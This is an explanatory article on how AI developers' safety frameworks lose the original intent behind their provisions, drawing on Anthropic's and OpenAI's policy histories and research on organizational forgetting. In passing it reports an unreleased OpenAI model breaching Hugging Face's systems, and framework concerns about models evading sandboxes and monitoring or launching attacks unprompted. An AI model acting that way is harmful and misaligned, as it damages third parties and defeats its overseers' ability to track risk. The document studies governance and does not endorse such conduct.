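# Loss of institutional memory about the intent behind AI safety policy provisions

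## AI safety policies and the people who know what they were for

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which safeguards it must adopt if its models develop particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy soon after. Each framework consists of provisions, which are individual rules such as thresholds, tests, triggers and reporting duties. Loss of institutional memory here means that a provision remains in force but the people who apply it no longer know what it was meant to prevent.

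Safety frameworks are unusually exposed to this loss because their rules are written for models that do not exist yet, and years can pass before anyone has to apply them. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of the RSP's third version, described the policy's core as conditional, or if-then, commitments: if a model passes a certain level of ability, the company must adopt stricter safeguards. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and first placed a model at the framework's Critical level on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's hacking ability. That is a gap of more than two and a half years in an industry where people change jobs often.

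### One threshold, taken apart

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is a good example because it has already triggered safeguards. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest edition, the capability threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background.

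The person Anthropic has in mind is close to an amateur. A separate threshold covers well-funded teams that could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop novel weapons. The model's help has to be significant, but Anthropic doesn't quantify "significant".

Past the threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The main one is a set of classifier guards, separate programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions under access controls. Anthropic also hires or rewards people to attack the guards, and it looks for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Separate security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

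This provision requires the classifier guards to be at least as robust as Anthropic's "initial Constitutional Classifiers", the company's first such system. A future employee can apply that standard only if somebody knows, or has recorded, how robust the first system was.

The reason for designing the safeguards this way is harder to find. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 announcement that the ASL-3 deployment standard is mainly about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of actors with modest resources and expertise. A fuller explanation is in the policy's changelog under May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. The threat model (the account of who could cause the harm and how) involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal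 jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than through theft of the weights, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk.

That reasoning explains why so much of the protection depends on the classifiers. A reader who has only the threshold and the list of protections could easily miss it, and might conclude that they exist to stop a single brilliant attacker and judge them on that basis.

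The wording of the rule has changed too. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early outside analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the first version's ASL-3 trigger as access that would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with a world without language models. A second part of the trigger covered low-level autonomous abilities. *Scaling AI Safely* objected that reasonable people would disagree about what counted as a substantial increase. Anthropic later reached a similar view of its own thresholds from experience. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial and found those results ambiguous as well. It had already switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution because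 it was uncertain.

### Who writes the rules, and how versions succeed one another

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy in practice, so whoever has that job holds much of the memory of what the provisions were meant to do. ARC Evals, an outside testing organisation now called METR, helped Anthropic write version 1.0.

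Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page with the current and past versions of its safety policy, including marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, gives the exact date of OpenAI's first version in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

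| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 |
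| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Rewrite announced | 18 August 2026 |

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that most of the existing document dates back to 2023. OpenAI was still using version 2 when it classified its Astra model two weeks after the announcement. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research through release, but no replacement for version 2 is known as of early December 2026.

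Anthropic released the second version of its safety policy thirteen months after the first. In 2026 it issued five versions in 134 days. Frequent revision gives a company more chances to lose track of the reasons behind a provision, but people who remember the last version are probably still around for the next one.

### Intent, and where an organization keeps it

The intent of a provision is what its drafters meant it to guard against and how they expected it to work. The wording can leave that intent unclear even when the provision is new. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI systems improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These are different because doubling productivity need not double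 progress. Within six weeks, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it had meant the pace of improvement. It could do so because the text was new and the people who wrote it were presumably still at the company. If the same question came up in 2031, staff who joined in 2029 might have to guess.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the same threshold again, to settle whether it would count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, yet much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, explaining that the threshold was supposed to catch the onset of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". The drafters seem to have had a general aim but no settled answer for this case. Some of what looks like lost intent never existed, and a successor may search for an original answer that nobody had worked out.

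Institutional memory is the knowledge an organization can still use. People are the most obvious place for it, and the most fragile. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relates that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2026, and that OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, the people closest to the Preparedness Framework's reasoning scattered weeks before the company set out to rewrite it, but outsiders have no easy way to check. Memory can also thin out without any resignations, because when a company grows quickly, the share of its staff who were present for the drafting shrinks.

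Documents last longer, provided they contain reasons as well as rules. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for some changes. The May 2025 entry on insiders gives an argument that a stranger could test, whereas the May 2026 entry on novel weapons records only that the company revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", without explaining that concern. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is also useful because it archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially modified, with their original wording and target dates and an explanation of what happened.

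Routines also preserve institutional memory, since people can keep doing something properly without recalling why. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, and each report must discuss notable departures from the practices described in the last. It also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, that by design covers only whether it followed its own procedures. These routines should catch a safeguard that quietly lapses, but they are less suited to catching one that everybody still carries out without understanding its purpose.

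The last store of this knowledge is outside the company. METR has its own recollection of what version 1.0 was for. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, compares the 2026 policy with its predecessors, and the GovAI researchers' notes will survive if staff leave the developer. But outsiders mostly know what the company published or told them in confidence.

### Three causes that leave the same mark

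In a hypothetical case, a developer relaxes its classifier guards on biology questions a few years from now. The cause could be forgetting, if nobody in the meeting knows that the guards were there to keep large numbers of amateurs from using an unguarded model. It could also be motivated reinterpretation, which means reading or recalling a provision in the way that suits one's interests, whether or not one notices doing it. For example, somebody may know or half know what the guards were for but, because they annoy paying customers, decide that "significantly help" has a narrower meaning than people used to think. Or it could be reasoned revision, if the company publicly states the original purpose, presents new laboratory evidence that the danger is smaller than it feared, and changes the rule. The marked-up text could be identical in all three cases.

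Developers' incentive to reinterpret their safety policies in self-serving ways was clear from the start. The Federation of American Scientists observed that safeguards cost money and that loose wording leaves room for a developer that does not want to follow the spirit of its policy. Such reinterpretation is easier when nobody is left who remembers what a rule originally meant and can object.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest candidate so far for reasoned revision. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. People disagree about how firmly the earlier text bound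 the company to pause. But in the announcement, Anthropic sets out what the 2023 policy was supposed to achieve, including pressure on itself to build safeguards and an example for rivals to copy, and concedes which of those hopes had failed. It says it changed the policy because thresholds had turned out ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements by itself. Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. It could not have rejected that idea as it did, because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, if it had forgotten what the policy was for.

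The stated reasons may not have been the only ones. The account comes from the party that benefits from looser commitments, and it describes in 2026 what people had in mind in 2023. OpenAI's August 2026 statement about why it created its framework has the same limitation. OpenAI recalled wanting a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning a response, which is plausible but is also what the company would want to have meant at that moment. A note from the time of drafting would be better evidence than either. GovAI concluded that version 3.0's honesty about constraints was better than keeping promises that a company will not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

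### The claim as a chain

The worry about lost memory amounts to a sequence of steps:

1. The drafters leave the reason for a provision out of the text, or put it somewhere nobody consults.
2. The people who remember the reason leave the company or move to other work.
3. Daily practice drifts away from the written rule, because nobody on hand can tell which departures matter.
4. Successors meet the provision as bare text and reconstruct a purpose from the words and from current habits.
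5. On that reading the provision looks redundant or needlessly costly, and the successors change it or drop it.

A company can preserve the intent behind a policy provision by recording it in a good changelog entry. The people who drafted the provision can also preserve it, for as long as they stay and remember accurately. Researchers in other fields have estimated how quickly know-how fades after people leave, which they call knowledge depreciation.

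A dropped provision is weak evidence that people forgot its purpose, since people who remember a provision's purpose sometimes drop it too. A provision can also survive word for word through several versions after its purpose has been forgotten, and to outsiders it will look like a success.

To measure this loss directly at an AI developer, a researcher would have to ask current staff what a provision is for, compare their answers with what the drafters wrote at the time, and repeat the exercise as staff changed. None of the policies, changelogs, company statements and outside reviews described above includes such a study. They contain a handful of cases, and in the best documented ones the company could still state the original purpose. Most of the evidence for the separate steps of this process comes from other industries, such as nuclear power, which have had decades to lose this kind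 of knowledge. The oldest AI safety framework is barely three years old, so there has been little time for the whole process to happen at any AI company.

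## What written thresholds leave out

A company can lose the reason for a provision before anyone leaves, because a drafter has to discard most of a threat model to turn it into a threshold. OpenAI's rule on biological weapons illustrates this, since the company describes both the threat and the tests.

### From a threat model to a test score

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the High level in biology, one step below Critical, OpenAI worries that terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents would become more likely and more frequent, but it gives no numbers. A drafter who feared one extra attack every twenty years and another who feared one every year could both have approved that wording.

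OpenAI's threshold describes the attacker as a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Whoever wrote it probably also made assumptions about the attacker's money, patience, helpers and access to a laboratory, but the threshold specifies only the technical background.

OpenAI's tests divide making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The threshold doesn't mention these stages, and OpenAI doesn't identify which one it thinks defeats most amateurs. A later reader would want to know, because a model that helps only with an easy stage adds little danger.

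Drafters also have to specify the ability that matters. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, objects that this wording doesn't make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If there are a million such novices, the threshold could mean enabling a hundred people to make a weapon or enabling all million.

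Nobody can test this ability directly, so OpenAI uses stand-ins. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests, without novices, of tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures or ordering materials over the internet. OpenAI can check the automated results with what it calls deep dives, which involve people, such as laboratory studies and attacks on the model by experts.

OpenAI sets a pass mark in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold. Staff put the test results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive.

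OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, explains that failing some tests can rule out a new level of ability, but passing them doesn't necessarily mean a model has reached that level. An employee who inherits the tests and pass marks without this explanation could easily mistake a pass mark for the threshold itself.

That second document also shows how little the wording of a threshold reveals about the harm behind it. In it, OpenAI repeats the biological threshold about novices almost word for word, but defines the harm as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

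Some of this loss is deliberate, and there is a good argument for it. If a threshold named one attacker and one route, a developer could avoid the threshold by pointing out that its model helps with a different stage. General wording also covers scenarios that the drafters never thought of, but it relies on readers already knowing roughly what it should cover.

### Reasons that nobody writes down

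Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing among physicists. In a 1974 paper, he described laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. None managed it from published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser.

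OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) includes tacit knowledge among the things that a Medium-risk model might pass on to weapons experts and that a Low-risk model, about as useful as a textbook, would not. The framework's drafters also had tacit knowledge of their own. A biologist who has spent weeks reading a model's answers may recognise "meaningful" help immediately and still struggle to write a rule that a newcomer could apply.

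In his later work, Collins distinguished knowledge that resists being put into words from knowledge that people could write down but don't, because they want to keep it secret or because it doesn't occur to them that anyone needs telling. Most of the reasons behind a provision are of the second kind, and drafters mostly leave them out.

Sometimes a reason seems too obvious to write down. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021. The company comes close to explaining that date elsewhere in version 2, where it refers to existing tools "without access to frontier AI". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so anyone working in the field in 2025 would have taken 2021 to mean the internet before chatbots. A reader in 2040 might see only an out-of-date year and change it to 2035 as a routine update. That would defeat the rule's purpose, because the comparison tools would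 then include powerful AI and hardly any new model would seem to add much.

Other reasons for a threshold are sensitive, since an exact account of which step defeats amateurs would also help them. OpenAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes for safety reasons, and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its employees can ask for summaries of test results and the advisory group's recommendations, but not always of the most sensitive material. A successor without the right access may therefore know little more about these reasons than an outsider.

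A vague phrase can also be a compromise. OpenAI's standard for High models is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch objected that this would be the right standard at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. People who disagree about whether one successful jailbreak a year is tolerable could still quickly agree on that phrase. Whether that happened at OpenAI is a guess, since drafters rarely admit in public which words cover up a dispute. If it did, their successors could recover the old argument but not an intended number, because the drafters never agreed on one.

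Some provisions are placeholders. The first version of Anthropic's policy included placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had replaced those tasks with other tests without updating the policy, although the ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an update. It argued that the new tests better measured what the placeholders stood for, which was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It could make this argument because people at the company still knew what the placeholders were for.

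A more worrying example in the same review is the "6x scaling buffer" that the policy had included, a safety margin to allow for models becoming more powerful between tests. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. Someone reading the number a decade later would probably assume it came from measurement.

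### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI wrote its Critical cybersecurity threshold in 2023, reworded it in 2025 and had to apply it in 2026, so we can see how useful the original text was in practice.

A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. The first is the zero-day condition, which concerns flaws that nobody has yet reported to the software's makers. In the beta, a model met this condition if it could use tools, without human help, to find such flaws and build working exploits of every severity "across all software projects". The second is the novel-attack condition, which covers a model that, given only a broad goal, can invent a new way to attack a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

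The beta preserved its reasons better than most policies because OpenAI put a rationale next to every threshold. For this threshold, the company explained that exploits for all software would lead to catastrophe through "unilateral actors", who could hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It considered new kinds of attack the most serious because they are scarce and unpredictable. At the Low level, it also explained that finding a flaw doesn't count as dangerous by itself because the harm comes from building and using an exploit.

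In 2025 OpenAI changed the zero-day condition from all software projects to "many hardened real-world critical systems". But it barely changed the explanation beside it, which still refers to exploits "for all software". None of the twelve entries in version 2's changelog mentions the new wording. One possible reason for the change is that no tester could ever show that a model can exploit every software project in the world, so someone reading the old wording literally could have waited forever for proof that the condition was met. The published record fits two explanations: OpenAI may have meant hardened, important systems all along and written "all software" as shorthand, or it may have changed its mind about what should count as Critical.

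That edit mattered on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI described its evidence that the Astra model had reached the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

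This is strong evidence about hardened systems. Even so, "many" is a generous reading, because the published examples cover a small number of targets and come nowhere near all software projects. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have had to read "all" loosely or rely on the novel-attack condition.

The consequences of crossing the threshold changed as well:

| | Zero-day condition | What happens to further development |
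|---|---|---|
| 2023 beta | All software projects | Continues only if safeguards bring the risk score back down to High; safety work may go on |
| 2025 version 2 | Many hardened critical systems | Requires safeguards; halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Practice, August to September 2026 | As in version 2 | Some work paused, smaller training runs continued, largest run restarted on 28 August |

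AGORA's copy of the beta includes the 2023 rule in full. OpenAI committed that if it reached or forecast a Critical level of risk, it would have enough safeguards in place by the time it got there to lower the risk score to High. Work that made models safer could continue, but work that made them more capable could continue only if the company could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort that might still be necessary.

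OpenAI planned to score the remaining risk by running the same ability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. By 2025 it had rejected this approach as flawed. AI Lab Watch explained that safeguards usually hold when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them with jailbreaks. The approach makes even less sense for a model still in training, because cutting the model off from the internet makes it safer but doesn't change its score on a hacking test. So a reader of the 2023 text can't tell what would have moved a partly trained model from Critical back to High, and possibly nobody at OpenAI had decided.

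Version 2 dropped the score and required safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical models. That was true of the safeguards, but in each category OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level.

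OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework used the word "halt", not "slow", for a company that had not specified a Critical standard.

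On 18 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold while smaller runs continued. It had also paused some training for two weeks, which it linked to a separate incident. Axios reported that in that incident another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical, and put Astra on general release on 3 September.

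Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt further development" and "specified". Smaller training runs continued throughout, so OpenAI didn't halt if the rule covers all training, but it mostly complied if the rule covers only scaling up. On whether the standard was specified, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists measures that protected Astra's internal development, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test the model had to pass before internal use. These measures are specific, and OpenAI may have had a fuller standard internally, but it didn't publish one comparable to the long appendix on High safeguards in version 2. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working at the end of September on a framework to codify the safety documentation it thinks training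 runs should require.

OpenAI's conduct in August looks more like the 2023 rule than the 2025 one. The company moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, and let other work resume as each project met the new requirements. Perhaps some staff remembered the earlier rule, but sensible engineers might have done the same without reading either version. OpenAI did fall short of the beta in one respect. The beta called for safeguards by the time a model reached the Critical level, but the company added many of the controls on Astra after finding that the model might already have reached it.

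In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the original commitment from memory. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that he wrote "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety and alignment. That fairly summarizes the spirit of the beta, but it leaves out what was supposed to trigger the action and what had to be in place before work could resume, the parts OpenAI needed that month.

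A reader in 2026 with only the 2023 text could learn what sort of catastrophe OpenAI feared, that its own systems were among the possible targets, why new kinds of attack worried it most, and that it didn't want a pause to stop safety research. They would still not know whether "all software projects" was literal, how much evidence should settle the question, or which safeguards would make it acceptable to continue training.

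It's also unclear how seriously the drafters took the possibility that the model itself would be the attacker, since "unilateral actors" sounds like people. One sentence in the beta addresses that possibility, requiring dependable evidence that a Critical model wouldn't start such attacks unless somebody told it to. AI Lab Watch found the sentence frustrating because OpenAI didn't say how to tell or what level of assurance it required. OpenAI was clearer in version 2, which added a warning at the High level that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. After the Hugging Face incident, that was perhaps the most relevant reason of all, and it was added in revision rather than lost.

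Copying a rule into a new document can separate it from its reasons. When OpenAI copied the Critical threshold into its governance framework as "Tier 3", it kept the 2025 wording and added examples of the abilities it had in mind, but left out the rationale. An employee who learns the rule from that document will know what a Tier 3 model can do but not why OpenAI drew the line there.

### Two understandings of one security standard

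OpenAI's drafters may have agreed on what they meant and failed to write it all down, whereas people at Anthropic seem to have disagreed from early on.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's. When that version came out, Karnofsky described confusion inside the company about what the ASL-3 security standard was for. Some people believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model weights from stealing them. Others believed the standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders.

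Anthropic put much of its security effort into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief can't quickly copy a file as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met the lower standard without them, and that the higher one was unrealistic in the time available. Whether the policy required one of Anthropic's main security projects therefore depended on which colleague one believed.

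This account comes from one person who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and a story about confusion under the old policy helps the case for a new one. But the policy's wording at the time supports the account. Before Anthropic's May 2025 change on insiders, which led to a dispute about who counts as one, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so a careful reader could have come to either view.

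Lost memory doesn't easily explain this case. Anthropic's policy was less than two years old when the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and many of the people who had worked on it were presumably still there to ask. Two understandings could exist side by side without anyone having forgotten anything.

A provision in a safety framework may never have had a single shared intent. Several people draft the framework, executives and board members approve it, and they can accept the same sentence for different reasons. If the people with one understanding leave, the rest will sincerely remember their own understanding as the original one. A researcher who later found that current staff disagreed with a former drafter could not tell whether the company had forgotten something or had always been divided, unless somebody had questioned each drafter separately at the time.

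This point has limits, since both groups at Anthropic presumably agreed that criminals outside the company must not get the weights. Drafters can agree on the core of a purpose but disagree about its edge cases, and the edge cases tend to cost money.

### A threshold that Anthropic corrected

The wording of a provision can fit its purpose poorly from the start, and a company that still knows the purpose can correct the wording. Anthropic appears to have done this in May 2026, when version 3.3 changed the wording of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but kept the purpose. If the one-line reason in the changelog is accurate, somebody at Anthropic must have known the threat model independently of the rule, compared the two and decided that the rule did not match it.

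When Anthropic added a threshold above ASL-3 for these weapons in March 2025, it described AI that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 is the rule about well-funded teams that could use a model in place of a scarce specialist. Some of the change in wording may have come with the rewrite in version 3.0 rather than with version 3.3. The newer wording preserves more of the scenario, because a reader can see that the obstacle is a shortage of specialists and how a model would remove it.

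Another possible explanation is that Anthropic changed its mind about the threat and then described the edit as better tracking, in which case the purpose changed too. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, and a future employee who has only the changelog entry could bring the old mistake back without realising.

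## How fast organizations lose knowledge when people leave

A future employee puzzled by a changelog entry may still be able to ask a colleague who was there when Anthropic wrote it. How long that stays possible depends on how quickly people leave and how much of their knowledge stays behind. Researchers have mostly studied this loss of knowledge in factories, where forgetting raises costs, which shows up in the accounts. They treat an organization's knowledge as a stock that depreciates.

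Estimates of how fast organizations lose knowledge vary widely. One implies that a shipyard that stopped work would lose nearly all its know-how within a year, while researchers who followed an engineering firm for seven years found almost no loss. Both could be accurate for their own settings, which makes it hard to choose a number for a safety team.

### The depreciation model

The standard model fits on one line:

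K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organization's stock of knowledge in month t. Researchers can't observe knowledge directly, so they measure it in units of past production, such as ships. The term q(t) is that month's production, which adds to the stock because people learn by doing the work. The parameter λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that remains this month. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing, and K is the total number of ships it has built. If λ is 0.75, it loses a quarter of its existing stock every month.

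Suppose a yard builds ten ships a month and λ is the share of its knowledge that it keeps each month. If λ is 0.96, its stock climbs towards 250 ships' worth of experience (10 divided by 0.04). If λ is 0.75, the limit is 40. If the yard then closes for six months, its output q(t) is zero, and it reopens with 78% of its knowledge in the first case and 18% in the second.

Researchers infer λ from costs. Factories have learning curves, meaning that each doubling of experience tends to cut the labour needed per unit by about the same percentage. Written with natural logarithms (ln), the relation is:

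ln(hours per ship) = a − b ln K(t−1) + other factors

Here a is a constant and b measures how much experience helps. The researcher tries a value of λ, uses it to rebuild the yard's history of K from its production records, and checks how well the equation matches the hours the yard actually used. The researcher repeats this for other values of λ and keeps the one that fits best.

The method only works if production goes up and down. While a yard keeps growing, total experience and depreciated experience both rise, and either can explain why ships get cheaper. But if production slumps and the next ships cost more, total experience can't explain the increase, because it never falls. The estimate of λ therefore depends mostly on what happens during and after slumps, so anything else that raises costs then will look like forgetting.

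### Ships, pizzas and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used monthly records from 16 American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They related each yard's output to its labour, equipment and accumulated experience. They estimated that a yard kept around 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75), so a yard that stopped building would keep about 3% after a year. They found no significant effect of hiring or departures on the loss. This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge leaves with people, although a yard's overall hiring and departure rates are a crude test of it.

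Darr, Argote and Epple then looked for the same pattern in fast food. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995) analyses a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, which belonged to one chain but had ten different owners. Pizzas got cheaper to make as a store gained experience, but that experience depreciated rapidly. What one store learned spread to other stores with the same owner but not to stores with different owners. All 36 presumably had the same corporate manuals, so the useful knowledge must have spread some other way, probably through contact between people.

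In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011, a wide-body airliner. The hours needed per plane fell at first, as a learning curve predicts, but rose after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard's estimate implies that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. This loss is much slower than in the 1990 shipyard study, but still enough to matter to a manufacturer with unsteady orders.

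Later researchers have tried to explain these slumps by causes other than forgetting. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary-source data from the US National Archives to control for changes in what each yard was building. If a yard switches to a more complicated ship during a slow month, its hours go up even if nobody has forgotten anything. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier researchers had and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

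*The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a 2025 book by César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge spreads through economies. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates of knowledge loss at 3% to 6% a month, compared with 15% to 25% in the 1990 study, and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for a loss of 6% a month, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

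*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski that also challenges the airliner result. Nickelsburg and Pilarski knew how McDonnell Douglas built its MD-80 airliner because they had analysed the company's costs in the 1980s. The three economists first looked at labour strikes, when assembly workers get out of practice and supervisors and managers fill in for them. If organizations forget quickly, planes should cost noticeably more for a long time after a strike. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal.

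Kleiner and colleagues then built a fuller model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded aircraft. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines sometimes demand that a manufacturer repair them with parts from unfinished planes. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without including forgetting. For the L-1011, the economists had no data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute, so their results weaken Benkard's estimate but don't refute it. The strikes were also short and the managers stayed through them, so they are weak evidence of what happens when managers leave.

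Work that more closely resembles policy drafting may involve even less forgetting. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) examined seven years of project data from an architecture and engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation", with learning speeding up as the firm gained experience. One possible reason is that engineers leave behind drawings and calculations that a successor can follow. But the firm also worked on projects throughout that period, so its staff had constant practice.

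### What goes when a person goes

Most of these researchers couldn't track individual workers, so they had to count the experience of a welder who had left the same as that of one who had stayed. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, avoided this problem by using records of ambulance crews in Mississippi. They calculated each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 trauma calls between 1991 and 2005. They then measured performance over the last five years of that period by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

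Ambulances suit this kind of study because dispatchers send whichever crew is nearby and free, so experienced paramedics don't get systematically easier or harder cases that would distort the comparison. David and Brachet could measure only speed, because the state didn't collect the data needed to link ambulance calls to patients' survival.

They split the standard model into parts. In simplified form, the company's stock of knowledge is:

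K(t) = λ × (past experience of staff who stayed) + γ × (past experience of staff who left) + (new experience of staff who stayed) + μ × (new experience of recruits)

The new parameters are gamma (γ), the share of a departed paramedic's experience that still helps the company, and mu (μ), the value of a recruit's recent work relative to a veteran's. The original model assumes that λ and γ are equal and that μ is 1, so in that model it makes no difference who leaves.

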